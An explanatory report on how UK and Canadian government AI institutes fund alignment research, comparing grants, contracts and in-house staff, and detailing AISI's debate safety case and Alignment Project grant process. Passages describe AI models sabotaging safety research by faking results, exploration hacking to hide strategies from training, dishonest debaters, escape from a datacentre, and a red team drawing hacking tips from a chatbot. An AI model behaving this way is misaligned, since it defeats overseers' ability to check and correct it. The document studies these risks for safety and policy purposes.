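# Funding outside alignment research or doing it in-house at government AI institutes

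## Two ways a government institute can get alignment research done

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight, including when the systems are more capable than today's. AI companies, universities and non-profits do much of it. Since 2023 several governments have also set up AI institutes, public bodies that study the risks of advanced AI, and some of these institutes support alignment research. They can employ researchers themselves or pay people elsewhere to do the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has done both. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a year younger than AISI, relies mainly on other organisations. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit, runs one part of its research, and the National Research Council (NRC), a federal research body, carries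 out the other.

### What alignment researchers work on

*Our priority research areas*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists two challenges that applicants for AISI's alignment grants can choose from. One is to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them. The other is to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

A typical problem in alignment research is that training often depends on human raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Developers commonly train a language model on human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and the training process adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. Resolution, a non-profit that AISI researchers helped to found in 2026, describes this as today's primary alignment technique. If the model rewrites thousands of lines of security software, or produces a proof that only a few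 specialists can follow, a rater who misses a flaw will approve the answer, and training then strengthens whatever produced it. Over time the model may get better at passing inspection without getting better at the task. More capable models make this worse, because their work becomes harder to check while the raters' abilities stay the same. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) gives a similar reason for funding the field, which is that current methods of control will probably not suffice for future systems.

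Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that would let people supervise such systems. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that a person can weigh an objection more easily than find it unaided. Whether debate works is partly a mathematical question about whether honest argument is the winning strategy. It also needs experiments because, as Resolution's founders point out, a safe strategy is of no use if practical training never reaches it. Other methods split the work between a proposer and a checker. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system of this type with an AISI grant. One component proposes hypotheses and a second, which the developers train to have as little agency as possible, checks them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects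 to advance AI alignment research* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks models absorb a good understanding of human values from human text, and that developers can learn from their mistakes because progress has come in small steps. The second argument assumes that somebody notices the mistakes, which the supervision problem puts in doubt. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that the companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give much confidence beforehand that it will be safe. A government can spend money on alignment research without settling this dispute, as long as it thinks the pessimists have a fair chance of being right.

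### The UK and Canadian institutes

The UK prime minister announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, and the government published its functions on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the institute gave the existing Frontier AI Taskforce a more permanent form. The institute is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

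Most people associate such institutes with model testing. The UK government listed it first among three core functions in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ahead of foundational safety research and information exchange. It argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. When Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, started there in April 2024, most of the technical work was testing for dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards, he recalled in *Why I joined AISI* (2024).

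The same founding paper makes the case for going beyond tests. It concedes that evaluations may miss the limits of a system's capabilities and may fail to show that safeguards work, and it rules out certifying any system as safe. It also lists loss of control, in which human overseers can no longer constrain a system, among the risks. A test can reveal that a system deceives its operators, but somebody still has to find out how to build one that does not. For that purpose, the government allowed the institute to "conduct and support" fundamental research in promising directions that others neglect, so from the start it could do the research itself or fund others to do it.

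By mid-2026 AISI had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*, and it tested unreleased models, did its own research and awarded grants. Canada's institute is much smaller. The government launched it on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). A dedicated office in the federal innovation department oversees the research agenda and deals with partners abroad.

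### Staff, grants, delegated programmes and contracts

In-house research is done by the institute's own employees. The institute chooses the question, and a manager can change it the following week. The institute keeps what the researchers learn for as long as they work there.

A grant pays an outside researcher to carry out an agreed project. The institute announces the subjects it wants to support, researchers propose projects, and the institute selects some of them. The recipient then makes the daily decisions. Partners can also add money to a fund that one body runs, which is called co-funding. AISI's grant fund, the Alignment Project, has company, philanthropic and government partners.

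In a delegated programme, the institute agrees a purpose and a sum with another organisation, which then invites proposals and chooses among them. Canada's institute funds research through CIFAR in this way, under a contribution agreement. Investigators propose the research, and a council of experts with two academic co-directors guides the programme. The other half of this small institute's structure is the NRC's stream, where the institute keeps control of the research questions. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), the NRC works under a memorandum of understanding on projects that serve direct government priorities.

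Buying research is different. The Scottish Government's *Grant funding and procured goods and services contracts*, an annex to its public finance manual, gives a clear official account of the difference. Under a procured contract, a public body sets out what it wants to buy and pays a supplier to provide it. Under a grant, it contributes to somebody else's project because the project serves its policy aims. In doubtful cases, officials should ask whether the authority needs the work to be completed or merely wants it to be. If the authority would have to finish the job or pay someone else to do so if the provider stopped halfway, that points towards a contract.

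The test works quite well for an AI institute. Suppose AISI commissions secure testing software for a model that a company will release in the spring. If the software isn't finished, AISI must fill the gap, so a contract is the right choice. If a mathematician gives up on a theorem about debate, AISI doesn't have to provide the theorem to anyone. It would also struggle to specify the deliverable, because the theorem may be false. Outside alignment research, or at least its more exploratory part, therefore fits a grant better than a purchase.

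Grants and contracts also differ in their remedies. A funder can stop a grant or reclaim the money, whereas a buyer may go to court to force completion. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, an authority actively manages the outputs of a contract but has only limited control over a project it supports with a grant. Recipients pay no value added tax on grants, while most procured services are subject to it.

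Modern grants are stricter than this contrast implies. In *Grant Agreements*, updated in September 2026, the UK Cabinet Office expects milestones, financial and delivery reports, and clauses that let a department suspend payment or recover money. It also considers it good practice to release each regular payment only after satisfactory returns. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* similarly promised monthly payment in arrears, subject to milestone reports, under standard terms that recipients could not negotiate. Trowers & Hamlins, another law firm, thinks stricter agreements have blurred the line between a grant and a public contract.

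The distinction still matters when the funder decides it wants different work. Under the Cabinet Office rules, a department that wants to change a grant after the award must justify the change, negotiate it with the recipient and revise or replace the agreement, probably with legal advice. Reporting conditions let a funder check that researchers are doing the project they proposed, but not assign them a different one.

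| | In-house research | Contract | Grant | Delegated programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who frames the question | The institute | The institute, in a specification | The researcher, within the institute's scope | The researcher, within a scope that the institute and the other body agree |
| Who chooses the people | The institute, by hiring | The institute, usually by competitive tender | The institute, by selecting proposals | The other body |
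| How the institute changes course | It reassigns staff | It varies the contract | It renegotiates the agreement | It negotiates with the other body |
| What it can do if the work fails | Move the staff to another problem | Enforce the contract | Stop or reclaim payment | Use the terms of its agreement with the other body |

### What the choice depends on

An institute weighing these arrangements has to consider cost, reach, speed, control of the agenda and the expertise it will be left with.

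The costs of the two approaches are hard to compare because a salary pays for one person, while a grant pays for a project that may include several people's time and their computing. Awards from AISI's fund in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. A fund also takes staff time, because someone competent has to read the proposals and reports.

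Outside funding gives a government institute access to researchers it probably couldn't hire. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT hold one of AISI's grants, for work on incentives and information in the control of AI, and neither seems likely to take a post in a London ministry.

An institute's existing staff can start on a new problem at once, whereas a fund has to write a call, wait for proposals, choose among them and sign agreements. AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 and announced its first awards nearly seven months later, on 19 February 2026. The delay was partly due to the open competition, and a funder that doesn't hold one can move much faster. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, confirmed a $160 million grant six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient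 Giving* (2026). Public bodies have less freedom to work this way. In-house research can also start slowly, because an institute with no alignment staff has to recruit first.

Agenda control is the power to decide which questions people work on, and to change them midway. Irving gives an example in *Reflections on AISI*, his account of leaving the institute. Soon after he arrived, AISI formed a team for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It later split the team into several, because risks that companies already accept and defend against need different scrutiny from risks whose plausibility they still dispute. A funder with sixty grantees cannot make such a change by its own decision, as an employer can. But control can also narrow the research. Irving thinks that groupthink, among other causes, has confined safety work inside AI companies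 to a fairly narrow set of strategies, and nothing protects a government team from the same problem.

An organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use research done elsewhere, which economists and management scholars call absorptive capacity, depends on what its own staff know. An institute that gives all its research money away risks receiving reports that nobody inside can judge. Relying on a few specialists is also risky because they can leave, as Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team did in 2026 to found Resolution.

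Irving thinks some of AISI's research was valuable because it took place inside the government, and some because AISI was an independent organisation with talented people. Research that draws on secret information, or that ministers need for a decision, is of the first kind and is hard to hand to outside researchers. The theory of debate mostly needs good mathematicians who are free to publish awkward results, and a university can employ them. Some experiments need full access to the newest models or full-scale training runs. Irving concedes that these go most smoothly inside the AI companies, where neither a government employee nor a grantee has much of an advantage.

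### Main events, November 2023 to October 2026

- 2 November 2023: The UK government publishes the functions of its new AI Safety Institute.
- 15 October 2024: The AI Security Institute, still under its old name, opens grants of up to £200,000 for systemic AI safety.
- 12 November 2024: Canada launches its AI Safety Institute.
- 12 December 2024: CIFAR appoints Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis to lead its part of the Canadian research.
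- 14 February 2025: The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 6 May 2025: AISI publishes a research agenda that covers technical solutions as well as risks.
- June 2025: The Canadian institute and CIFAR announce ten Catalyst grants, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) records.
- 30 July 2025: AISI launches the Alignment Project with over £15 million; Canada joins through a C$1 million partnership.
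- November 2025: Two longer Canadian projects, called Solution Networks, begin.
- 19 February 2026: The AI Security Institute announces 60 alignment awards, total funding of £27 million and a new round for the summer.
- June 2026: AISI alignment researchers and the research group Timaeus launch Sequent, later Resolution, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026).
- By August 2026: The AI Security Institute no longer expects to run a similar programme that year.
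- By August 2026: Resolution announces its $160 million grant.
- October 2026: The AI Security Institute still advertises a post for a workstream lead under the heading "Alignment".

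## Using the institute's own staff: the UK alignment team

AISI's in-house alignment research grew out of its work on safety cases. The institute's August 2024 post *Safety cases at AISI* set out a plan to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, with a focus on loss of control. A developer can defend releasing a weaker model by showing that it lacks the skills to cause severe harm. Once a model has those skills, the developer needs a different argument, and AISI wanted to find out what that argument would look like.

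Nobody could write a full safety case in 2024, because it would depend on methods that did not yet work. A sketch instead assumes that certain experiments will succeed and lists the evidence a developer would then have to produce. AISI began working on sketches with two frontier AI companies and with research groups such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. In November 2024 it published a template for one part of a safety case, which shows how a developer could argue that a model has no offensive cyber capabilities.

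After AISI split its Safety Case Team, the work differed by type of risk, as Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI*. AISI's staff could attack the defences that companies already had, for example against users who want help with biological weapons. AI control tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its developers. No company had defences of this kind when AISI began, so the staff simulated them, with one group defending and another attacking. Alignment offered even less to test, since the worry is mostly about models that do not exist yet.

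The AI Security Institute then recruited separately for control and alignment. A job advertisement with a June 2025 deadline still described the alignment team as new and named Irving as the leader of its research. The team's head was Benjamin Hilton, who had worked at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, according to his Alignment Forum profile. The team was probably small, though no headcount seems to be public. Resolution names Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts among the founders who came from the team and mentions others who joined them.

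The alignment team mostly worked on methods for future models, while a separate group at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests existing models for misalignment. AISI's early 2026 job advertisement, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes this group as a specialised part of the institute's Red Team, which probes AI systems for weaknesses. In April 2026 AISI published an update on how it tests whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research.

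### The team's agenda

The team published its own agenda in May 2025, a day after UK AISI's institute-wide *Our Research Agenda*. UK AISI starts there from the premise that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond human level. It also thinks alignment researchers coordinate badly. The most useful problem to work on depends on what everyone else is doing, which is hard to see, so people choose problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others.

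The team's remedy was to take a promising proposal, write the safety case that a developer relying on it would need, and look for holes. It expected many of the holes to be well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. It could then pay specialists in those fields to work on them, so in-house research was partly a way to find problems for outside researchers. The team estimated that the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment.

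The team chose honesty as its first subject. Many routes from a misaligned system to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action was dangerous. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general. The team wanted what it calls asymptotic guarantees, proofs that a training process will produce a system with a certain property given enough data, time and computing power. Such proofs need support from experiments because real training has limited resources. One reader of the agenda replied that debate would probably not work out, but the smaller problems would be useful anyway.

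### The safety case for debate

Debate was the first method the team put through this process. Suppose one AI system submits a large change to a piece of software, and a second system reviews it and claims that a certain function gives the wrong result. The first system traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one step, and they continue until they disagree only about which version of a library the company's servers run. A human judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

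*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. One copy of the model answers questions from staff and cannot run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, does one or two weeks of human work in perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues try to show that this agent will not sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

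The company would have to establish four things. The first is that training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as anyone could. The main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One possible check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues have several such ideas but say they do not know how to get a robust guarantee.

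Good play must also lead to correct answers. The company cannot check this directly, because it needs debate for questions that its staff cannot answer. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with a process that they assume would give mostly true answers but that is too large to run. In it, the debaters set out a tree of every possible argument and counterargument, and human judges rule on every branch. A real debate follows a single path through this tree and gives evidence about the whole, much as one game of Go between strong players gives evidence about which moves were best. The comparison holds only if the single path leads to the same result as the whole tree and the judges do not make systematic mistakes.

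The model must then behave the same way after the company starts using it. To ensure this, the company keeps training it. Any answer or action can be debated, and the company regularly updates the model based on the results.

Finally, the remaining mistakes must not add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues assume that each mistake is as harmful as it could be and ask how many the agent would need to cause a disaster. To use invented figures, an agent that carries out 1,000 actions in a run and makes a mistake in 0.1% of them will make about one mistake per run, so it will rarely manage sabotage that takes 20 bad actions. The argument could fail, because a capable model might save its mistakes for a single run. Resetting the datacentre makes this harder, although copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

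Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence blank at two points in their diagram, one on how training could go wrong and one on whether small errors in parts of an argument can change its outcome. They doubt that single mistakes would be harmless with the most dangerous systems, and they conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". In experiments, debate has helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters knew more than the judges, but the effect has not carried over to cases with little or no difference in knowledge.

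A broader criticism, made in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is that alignment researchers tend to use a safety case to justify a system that has already been developed, while engineers in safety-critical industries use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This is partly fair, because Buhl and colleagues list three threats from the agent (sabotage, malicious code and escape) but examine only sabotage. However, their sketch would require the company to choose its training method and datacentre layout to fit the argument before using the model.

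### Prover-estimator debate

The sketch relied on a debate protocol that its creators had not yet published. The protocol was meant to solve the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had found in experiments with people. Her debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the opponent would ask where.

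*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. A computer can quickly test whether a very large number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of one that isn't. A dishonest debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one range does contain a factor. In the older form of debate, the honest debater has to pick a range to challenge, usually picks one without a factor and loses.

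The new protocol gives the two systems different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The debate then goes on as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's last probability for the current claim was too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into parts.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts.
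3. The protocol compares the new probabilities with the old one. If the estimator gave the claim 50% and now gives its parts probabilities that imply 80%, a prover who said "too low" gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight for that round. A prover who said "too high" loses as much.
4. The prover picks one part, and the process starts again with that part as the claim. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

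In the example of the large number, the estimator no longer has to find the false range and can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover cannot find the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimator is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error falls to 0.01 at most, so the prover gains almost nothing from confusing its opponent.

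Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims is guaranteed a minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does, provided its argument is stable. They also prove that some estimator needing only moderately more computing power can hold any given dishonest prover's average reward below this minimum, roughly in proportion to how often the prover's answers are right. If training reaches the best strategies for both sides, the prover will therefore answer almost all questions correctly.

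An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cause only small errors in its conclusion. The number ρ measures this. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ times ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies found effective. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong at once to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. By the same definition, an argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, however many studies or experts support each step. The minimum reward for honesty is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the debate, so it shrinks quickly when ρ is large.

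The protocol therefore works poorly for arguments that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, and may reject a correct answer if the prover has no stable argument for it. Rejecting correct answers makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because the limit on a dishonest prover's reward does not depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use debate for the rest.

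The theorem leaves much of the safety case unproved. It shows that a good enough estimator of limited size exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, which are unavailable in practice. It is not known whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. The size limit also includes a factor that grows eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten, so the prover must break each claim into only a few parts.

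The conditions are also demanding. For a guarantee that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly, with a ρ of 2 and four levels, the prover must be able to solve and stably argue all but about three questions in 10,000. The theorem also treats human judgement as correct, and the protocol has no check against a prover that uses the same word in different senses in different subclaims.

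The proof needed repair because the definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose in a version from 23 July 2026. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that current models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays. The theorem is compatible with that assessment because it holds under strong assumptions about models nobody has built.

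### What being inside government adds

Government employees can take research straight to the people who make policy. In his first few days at AISI, Irving helped with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the promises on AI safety that companies made around the 2024 summit in South Korea. He also found that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. AISI could present its own results to foreign officials together with those of METR and Apollo Research, two independent evaluators, and he thinks the officials took the combined results more seriously than they would have taken the evaluators' results alone.

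AISI's staff also deal directly with developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a team under Xander Davies got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours. The team passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. Irving thinks this kind of work has already strengthened the companies' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic now also monitor their models with methods from AI control, although he does not claim that AISI caused this.

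Early access to models is useful mainly for testing. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, worked mostly on testing models before their release when he was at AISI. A university researcher who wants to know whether a new model would sabotage safety research usually has to wait until it is released.

Changing direction is easier, too, because there is no grant to renegotiate. When Irving joined, he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases and 20% on broader questions. By the end he spent 20% on alignment and 80% on work across most of the institute's research teams. Being in government did not slow him down much. Irving found AISI less bureaucratic than Google DeepMind when he arrived. It became somewhat more bureaucratic as it grew, but he says its staff gained more freedom by producing good results.

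Most of these examples come from testing and policy advice. Among the alignment team's work, the safety case sketches benefited most clearly from AISI's contacts, because the institute developed its wider programme of sketches with companies and other research groups.

### Does alignment theory need to be in government?

When Irving left Google DeepMind, he expected to give up safety research and advise policymakers instead, because he thought most of the research belonged inside AI companies. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls that view a "bad take" and argues that independent groups can do far more than he had assumed. He therefore distinguishes between work that benefits from being in government and work that only needs a good independent group. He does not say which kind alignment theory is, but the answer is fairly clear from the history of the debate research.

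Six people wrote the prover-estimator paper, but only Irving worked on it at AISI. Two were at Google DeepMind and three at universities in California and Texas. The three academics found and fixed the error in the main theorem, and two of them acknowledge outside grants, one from Coefficient Giving and the other from the US National Science Foundation. Irving has also worked on debate at several employers. He co-wrote the original proposal in 2018, while at OpenAI, and an improved version in 2023, shortly before he left Google DeepMind. The latest paper lists him as a member of Resolution.

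The proof did not require secret information, unreleased models or access to ministers. A government salary paid for some of Irving's time, but a university salary or a grant could have done the same. The work on debate theory therefore seems to be good independent research that did not need to be done in government.

There is a stronger argument for having government staff work on the safety case. By August 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said they planned to use safety cases, or something close to them, for highly capable models. Officials may one day have to decide whether to believe one. Somebody who has written a sketch knows to ask for evidence that a model is not exploration hacking, and knows that a developer probably cannot supply it yet. Academics could also write such a sketch, and Marie Buhl, the lead author of this one, was also affiliated with the Centre for the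 Governance of AI, a think tank. But the government would still need employees who understood it well enough to question a company.

In-house theory also helped AISI decide what to fund. UK AISI's list of research questions for the Alignment Project has unusually detailed sections on debate and similar methods, because its own teams and their collaborators had worked on them. This gave outside researchers better-defined problems, but the list also leaned towards what the staff already knew, and AISI said it wanted to bring other subjects up to the same level. Irving advises newer institutes abroad to do some research themselves to build technical capacity, but not to try to evaluate nearly every risk, as AISI does. These benefits are a reason to employ some theorists even if a university could do the same theory equally well.

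The answer could change if AI systems take over much of the work. Resolution plans to automate a large part of its theoretical research, and its founders expect companies to hold back some of their best models for long periods or share them only with organisations that have strong security. A theorist in a government institute with early access to those models might then have an advantage that mathematicians have not needed so far. Resolution intends to strengthen its security to get such access, so its founders evidently think a non-profit can get it too.

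## Setting up and running a grant fund: the Alignment Project

AISI set up the Alignment Project to pay outside specialists to work on problems like those in its alignment team's agenda. It had already tried out most of the procedure on two smaller schemes.

### Two smaller schemes

The Systemic AI Safety Grants, which the government announced at the AI summit in Seoul, were AISI's first grants. They funded 20 projects on how AI might disrupt society rather than on alignment. According to the AI Security Institute, these included an Alan Turing Institute study of AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and a University of Edinburgh project on an AI guide to investment strategies.

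The £5 million Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. If AISI liked it, one of its researchers, called a research sponsor, helped them turn it into a full application. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, applicants would hear back within two to four weeks, work with the sponsor for about two weeks and get a decision within another four. AISI would then pay successful applicants monthly in arrears, provided they reported on their milestones.

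The government's grant-finding website listed slower terms for the same fund. Under that listing, UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*, each of the two decisions could take 12 weeks, and AISI would normally pay recipients at the end of the project, after approving a final report. Payment terms affect who can apply, because a university can pay a researcher's salary for a year while it waits for the money, but a non-profit with five employees probably can't.

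AISI kept the Challenge Fund's two-stage application, research sponsors and monthly payment for the Alignment Project, so it was presumably satisfied with them. But it raised the largest ordinary grant fivefold to £1 million, let companies apply, and set one deadline for everyone, whereas the Challenge Fund had promised each applicant an answer within a set time of applying. With one deadline, reviewers can compare all the proposals and choose the best set. But they have to read everything at once, and a researcher who has a good idea just after the deadline must wait for the next round.

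AISI also dropped the Challenge Fund's condition that research "would not otherwise occur without this funding" when it set the Alignment Project's selection criteria. This made assessment simpler, because applicants can rarely prove such a claim. But the Alignment Project may pay for work that a philanthropist would have supported anyway, since a few funders know most of the researchers in the field.

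### Writing the call

A funder that defines its problems narrowly gets proposals it can compare, but mostly from people who already know the problems. AISI combined a broad scope with detailed suggestions. Any project that addressed one of its two challenges (preventing dangerous actions by AI systems, and designing systems that don't attempt them) was eligible. Under these challenges, AISI listed research questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and told readers to go straight to their own field. The fields include information theory, complexity theory, economics and probabilistic methods, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. In a post on the forum LessWrong, AISI said it had deliberately concentrated on areas that AI safety researchers underrate.

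In the section for economists, for example, UK AISI asked what to reward when reporting the probability of an event changes that probability. Suppose an AI system warns that a bank has a 30% chance of failing. Depositors read the warning and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the developers reward the system for accurate forecasts, they may also be rewarding it for causing the events it forecasts. An economist can work on this without knowing how a language model works. The section also covers robust mechanism design, the search for rules that still work when their designers don't know everything the other party can do. This matters for AI because a model may have abilities its developers did not anticipate.

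AISI also accepted ideas that were not on its list, and it referred applicants to the lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It welcomed non-technical projects that fitted the priorities. This breadth makes proposals hard to compare, because a theorem about incentives and an experiment on a language model have little in common.

Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply, subject to checks for fraud and financial trouble. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives the detailed rules. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, so most PhD students could take part but not lead. Independent researchers could also apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive and manage the money. An organisation that sold goods or services on a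 market might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 of a certain type of UK public aid in three fiscal years. Some of these rules probably exist because a government department needs a legally registered organisation that it can hold to an agreement.

The fund was more open to newcomers from other disciplines than to beginners in research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invited people who had never considered alignment before. It also asked them for their five most relevant publications or other outputs and warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. A tenured economist could meet that standard more easily than a software engineer who had read about alignment for years.

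Applications were open for six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, a holiday period at many universities. Applicants could send questions only during the first two weeks, so a researcher who discovered the fund in late August could not ask any. AISI published general answers instead of replying privately, so that nobody gained an advantage.

### Expressions of interest and the shortlist

The expression of interest allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. A short form saves work for applicants and reviewers, especially unsuccessful applicants. But an unfamiliar theoretical idea is hard to explain in 500 words to a reader from another field, so the form probably favours ideas the reader already partly knows.

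AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff checked each application for eligibility. Research sponsors then assessed whether the eligible proposals were relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver. Applications had to pass all five criteria.

Theorists probably found the fourth criterion the most awkward. It required proposals to be actionable, with tangible outputs, a plausible route to use, and some thought for the needs of industry or regulators. A mathematician who wants to prove one step of a longer argument about debate may have to admit that the result will be useless unless somebody proves the other steps. UK AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between quick and distant results. Several theoretical projects won grants, so the criterion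 did not rule them out.

AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight, and gave the remaining 700 or so applicants no individual feedback. Writing to all of them would have been a huge task, but many were presumably the newcomers AISI hoped to draw into the field, and without reasons for the rejection they had little to help them improve. They could revise their proposals for a later round, though by August 2026 AISI did not expect to run a similar programme that year.

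### Working with a research sponsor

The AI Security Institute (AISI) assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, and the pair had four weeks to produce a full application. The sponsor could help to narrow the question, point out risks in the method and match the budget to the work. Sponsors could also help with the theory of change, meaning the applicant's account of how the research would make AI safer. The sponsor checked the proposal one last time before the applicant submitted it.

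Most funders leave applicants to write alone and send them comments afterwards, if at all. AISI's approach of having sponsors talk with applicants as they write makes more sense for a fund that wants people from outside the field. A complexity theorist may know how to prove a theorem about two competing programs but not which assumptions would be absurd for a real language model, and an hour with a sponsor could save months of work on the wrong version. AISI's staff also learn what outside experts think of their problems. However, this takes time that AISI's researchers could spend on their own research.

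Sponsors have a lot of influence because they review the expressions of interest and then shape the proposals that survive. They may also come to want their own applicants to win, so AISI excluded them from the final assessment to avoid what it called advocacy bias, and did not allow them to tell applicants the result. This helps keep the competition among shortlisted proposals fair, but it does less for applicants whose ideas sponsors rejected as strange at the first stage, because no independent panel saw those ideas.

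### Review and decision

Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, and a moderation board also considered them. Such a board normally compares marks from different reviewers, since some are more generous than others. The guidance also mentions an assessment panel that makes recommendations and a selection board that decides what to fund. AISI funded 60 of the 101 shortlisted projects, but the overall success rate was below 8%. Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, based on 1,200 words and a list of publications.

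Each partner in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria. This was probably necessary to raise money from several sources, because a philanthropist or another government has to justify its own spending. But applicants could not know in advance exactly how every funder would judge them. The money from AI companies also raises questions about independence.

The Alignment Project also has a board of advisers, who guide its research direction. UK AISI names seven, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero won one of the grants. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the expression of interest onwards, and it has not described the advisers as judges of individual proposals. In such a small field, the well-known experts a fund wants as advisers, or their colleagues, will often want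 to apply for its grants. Excluding them all would deprive the fund of either good advice or good projects. Publishing who took part in each decision would be a safeguard with less loss.

### The planned and the actual timetable

| Stage | Planned date | Who assessed the proposals | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for expressions of interest | 10 September 2025 | | More than 800 |
| Shortlist | 17 September 2025 | Research sponsors | 101 |
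| Deadline for full applications | 15 October 2025 | | Up to 101 |
| Funding decisions | 5–19 November 2025 | Expert reviewers and boards | 60 |
| Start of projects | Within about two weeks of signing | | 60 |

AISI announced the awards on 19 February 2026, three months after the last planned date for decisions. This was 23 weeks after the application deadline, instead of the planned eight to ten. The 23-week wait was close to the slower of the Challenge Fund's two timetables.

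AISI has not explained the gap, but the plan was tight. It left one week to assess the expressions of interest, although staff could start on the early ones before the deadline. If they had waited, they would have had to assess about 160 per working day. This was the fund's first round, as AISI told applicants who asked about their chances, so it had no earlier figures from which to predict the number of applications.

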